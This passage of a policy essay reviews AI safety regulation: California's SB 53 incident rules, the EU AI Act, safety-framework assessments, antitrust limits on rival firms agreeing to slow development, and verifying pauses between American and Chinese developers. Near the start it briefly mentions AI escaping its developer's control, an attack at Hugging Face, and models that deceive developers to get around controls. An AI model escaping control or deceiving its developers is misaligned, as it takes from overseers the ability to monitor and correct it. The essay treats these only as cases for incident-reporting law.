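SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they will handle catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so a company can comply by making only weak commitments in its framework and following them.

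Its definition of an incident has gaps too. An AI that escapes its developer's control counts if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would count only under a vaguer provision, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls and exempts some tests.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them only from August 2026. Meta refused to sign the code of practice and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act.

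These laws seem to have changed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute reports that as the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks. xAI is the most important case, because the example of more careful companies doesn't seem to have changed its behavior much. But the institute's reviewers found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release, and xAI still failed their assessment overall.

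Mistral, the European company, came last, but the reviewers' evidence ended two months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. The next few editions of the index will be a fairer test of the Act. Europe had some influence even before the Commission could enforce those rules. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the Commission had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos by 1 June.

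### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

None of these five measures limits how fast companies develop AI. Amodei wants the leading companies to agree on such a limit and has asked for an exemption from competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Without an exemption, such an agreement carries legal risk. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent business of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

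American officials have been hostile to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, speaking for himself, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, because the combination would protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view from the administration. Critics of big companies agree on this point, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

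The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their safety work. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Miller, argues that existing law leaves them more room than the public debate suggests. American courts judge many joint research and standard-setting projects by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Sharing a test for dangerous abilities should be fairly easy to defend that way.

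An agreement to delay products is harder to defend. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether such an agreement was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection, and lawyers could reasonably give either answer. The threat of even a doubtful lawsuit deters companies, since a plaintiff who wins an American antitrust case can collect three times its losses. The companies could avoid most of this risk if Congress set the limit itself, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals.

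Customers wouldn't necessarily lose everything the plaintiffs fear. In Gan's model, a limit on research frees computing power for serving customers, so they could use today's AI models more while they waited longer for better ones. Gan doesn't show that this would leave them better off, because the model doesn't include prices. But the result gives a court a reason to treat a limit on research differently from an agreement to raise prices.

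### Chinese developers and the problem of checking

An American limit wouldn't bind Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek hadn't published safety frameworks, and that the grades it gave them mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own efforts. An international agreement looks distant, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two governments moving further apart.

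If American companies stopped for a year while Chinese ones continued, a lead of three months would probably disappear. Catching up might take longer than three months, because some Chinese developers train on the answers of American models and would have no new models to copy. But a pause that depends on their need to copy is fragile, and a government that fears losing the race would be reluctant to try it.

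Even rivals willing to be careful need some way to check on each other. Outsiders argued about whether Anthropic's training delay was real, and an evaluator inside the company could have told them. Imperfect checks can still be useful. In the earlier example of two firms racing for a prize, where a fast firm adds a 40% risk of disaster, each firm should be careful only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will be. Suppose a firm starts out 50% sure, and inspectors would catch a cheating rival 80% of the time and never accuse an honest one. A clean report then raises the firm's confidence to 83%, so it should stay careful. If inspectors would catch only 60% of cheats, a clean report raises its confidence to just 71%, so it should race.

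Inspectors inside American companies might reach that standard, since they can read internal records and question staff. Nobody has comparable access to companies in both America and China. Satellites can spot a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts, but they can't show what its chips are computing. A secret programme would bring the greatest advantage if everyone else had slowed down, so both governments would want strong checks before relying on an agreement.

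### Rules that favour the largest companies

Ferguson's worry about barriers to new competitors applies to laws as well as private agreements. Suppose every developer had to pay $50 million a year for audits. Anthropic's revenue was over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and a company earning at that rate would spend about 0.1% of its annual revenue on the audits. A company with annual revenue of $200 million would spend 25%. The large company might welcome the rule even if the audits found nothing.

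Exempting small companies solves this problem, but a small company can still train a dangerous model or publish one that it has copied. SB 53 exempts developers earning less than $500 million a year from its main duties, and one of them might be the careless fifth developer in the example at the start. A better rule would depend on what a model can do. A small company making harmless models would pay nothing, while one making a model as dangerous as Mythos would have to meet the same standard as Anthropic. Governments could pay for the tests.

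Writing such a rule requires good measurements of danger, and the people best placed to make them often work for the leading companies. Regulators with their own experts could depend less on those companies' advice. Publishing the general standards for the tests would also let smaller developers challenge those standards. They can't challenge the American framework while the government keeps it private.
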